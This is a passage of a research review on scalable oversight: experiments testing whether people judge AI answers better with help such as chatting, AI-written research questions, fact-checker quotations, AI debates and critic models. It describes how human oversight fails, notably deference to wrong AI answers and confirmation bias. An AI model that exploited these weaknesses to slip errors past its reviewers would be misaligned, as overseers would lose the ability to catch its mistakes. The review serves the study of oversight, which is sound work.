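In an influential 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. The result seemed to show that people could supervise a model simply by talking to it, and the researchers suggested that participants did well partly because they cross-examined it.

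In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign that questioning the model helped. On exam-style questions from many subjects, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with a wrong one. Participants were most accurate when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model.

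A person who answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without evaluating the model's answers. Suppose she knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and the model is right 70% of the time. She gets 40 right herself and 42 of the other 60 by copying, for a total of 82. The model alone would get 70, and she would get about 55 alone if she guessed among four options whenever she didn't know. She has corrected the model only on questions she could already answer. As models improve, they will make fewer mistakes on those questions, and this strategy gives her no way to find their mistakes on the others.

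The reanalysis doesn't prove that people followed this strategy, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers. It also doesn't explain all of the 2022 result. In another part of that experiment, people answered questions about a long story they had no time to finish, so they could rarely know the answer in advance. The number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy in that part.

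Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and without help most participants could do little better than guess. In the smaller experiment, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. Those who only chatted were right 69% of the time. Those who also read AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, so neither group was more accurate than the model alone.

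The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, revised their estimates after seeing GPT-4's answer, and revised them again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

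The research questions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time and the others 74% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time. In both groups, people's confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

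Recchia and colleagues attribute this rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A small rise can be reasonable, because a search that could have exposed an error but didn't is some evidence that the answer is right. But these searches were unlikely to expose errors. Legal, medical and language experts examined the research questions for the 12 items that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of the questions would help a layperson find the right answer.

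These experiments used simple forms of help, two-option questions and models that are now old. Today's models could probably write better research questions. The participants were laypeople, and a surgeon might have known where to look. Even so, the results set a useful minimum standard for any assistant meant to improve oversight. People who use it should do better than people who simply copy the model's answers.

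### Evidence without a verdict

People may do better if an assistant shows them evidence and lets them draw their own conclusions. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this by having people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. This is the ordinary task of checking AI-written statements, unlike many of the items in Shi and colleagues' study.

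Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several unassisted people. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, below the people's 71.3%. Using the people's votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

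They then tested nine forms of help on the uncertain sentences, each with a different group of people, and compared the results with those of a tenth group that had no help. Only one form clearly raised accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. People in that group saw the fact-checker's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict.

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
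|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

(The figures in the first row don't quite fit the overall accuracy of 69.3%, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.)

With the full output, people gained most when the AI was right, but, as in Shi and colleagues' study, they also followed it when it was wrong. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong, perhaps because people could still use a relevant page that the fact-checker had misinterpreted.

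Such an assistant could show the doctor with the AI scribe the patient's words about the blood thinner next to the sentence in the note, without saying whether the two match. Like the source passages in the previous section, it could still mislead her if it showed the wrong part of the conversation.

When the researchers combined the AI's verdicts with votes from people who had seen the quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the increase from 89.3% may be due to practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, practised people with no help judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combining their votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy. By then, quotations no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and showing people the fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate.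 An organisation that adopts an assistant therefore needs to keep testing it as its reviewers gain experience.

### Debates between AI systems

In an AI debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Each copy is meant to expose the other's errors.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates and other methods in five experiments with 507 people. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and 57.6% of the time afterward. A single AI adviser did not help when it argued for the true statement in half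 of the cases and the false one in the other half.

This is a significant improvement, but people were still right only a little more often than by guessing. The percentages fit a group of about 92 people, too few to rule out that the true accuracy after a debate is 50%. Participants started below 50%, so part of the gain may have come from debates that only made them doubt their false beliefs and guess.

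Readers would have done much better by asking an ordinary AI system, if they could trust it. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the debaters, chose the true statement 85% of the time before it saw a debate. Debate is meant for cases where people can't trust a model's answer, so a fairer test would use questions that current models often get wrong. Jain and colleagues tested such cases and found that reading two opposing AI reports neither helped nor harmed people's judgement.

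### AI-written critiques

A critic model reads another model's output and points out possible flaws. Unlike a suggested answer, its comments give people reasons to doubt the output rather than accept it. A good comment also quotes a specific passage, which shows reviewers where to look, as highlighting does.

The best-known test of AI critics is from 2024 and mainly covers code. McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise ChatGPT's answers, partly by having contractors insert bugs into those answers. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors who worked alone. They also deleted some of its false alarms, so their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own, but they did not catch more of the real problems than CriticGPT did by itself.

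McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was substantial. Second contractors who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The gap overstates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some contractors may also have accepted problems that CriticGPT had invented.

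Newer evidence on text is encouraging but limited. *ExCritique* (2026) describes an interactive tool that displays many AI-written explanations with automatic quality scores. In a short, timed experiment, people found a greater number of problematic explanations with it than with a simpler tool. We would also need to know how many sound explanations they rejected to tell whether the tool improved their judgement.

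Critiques may also make reviewers' opinions more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with one paper can't show that the critique caused the agreement, but the risk is plausible. An organisation that asks several people to review a document may not get independent opinions if they all start from the same critique.

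Reviewers also need to know how many errors an AI critic misses. The text studies have little data on this, but recent tests on computer code measure it directly. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found that the best AI code reviewers catch about a third of known defects. One product, Gemini Code Assist, caught only 8.1% of them, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A programmer who judged it by the usefulness of its comments would probably trust it far too much.

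AI and human reviewers also tend to notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested for the same code. Of the many additional issues ChatGPT raised, about 40% were meaningful.

For the same reason, a second AI system cannot fully replace a person. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same items (a correlation of 0.60), while the correlation between unassisted people and either model was lower (about 0.41). In all eight datasets, people working alone correctly answered some questions that both models got wrong.
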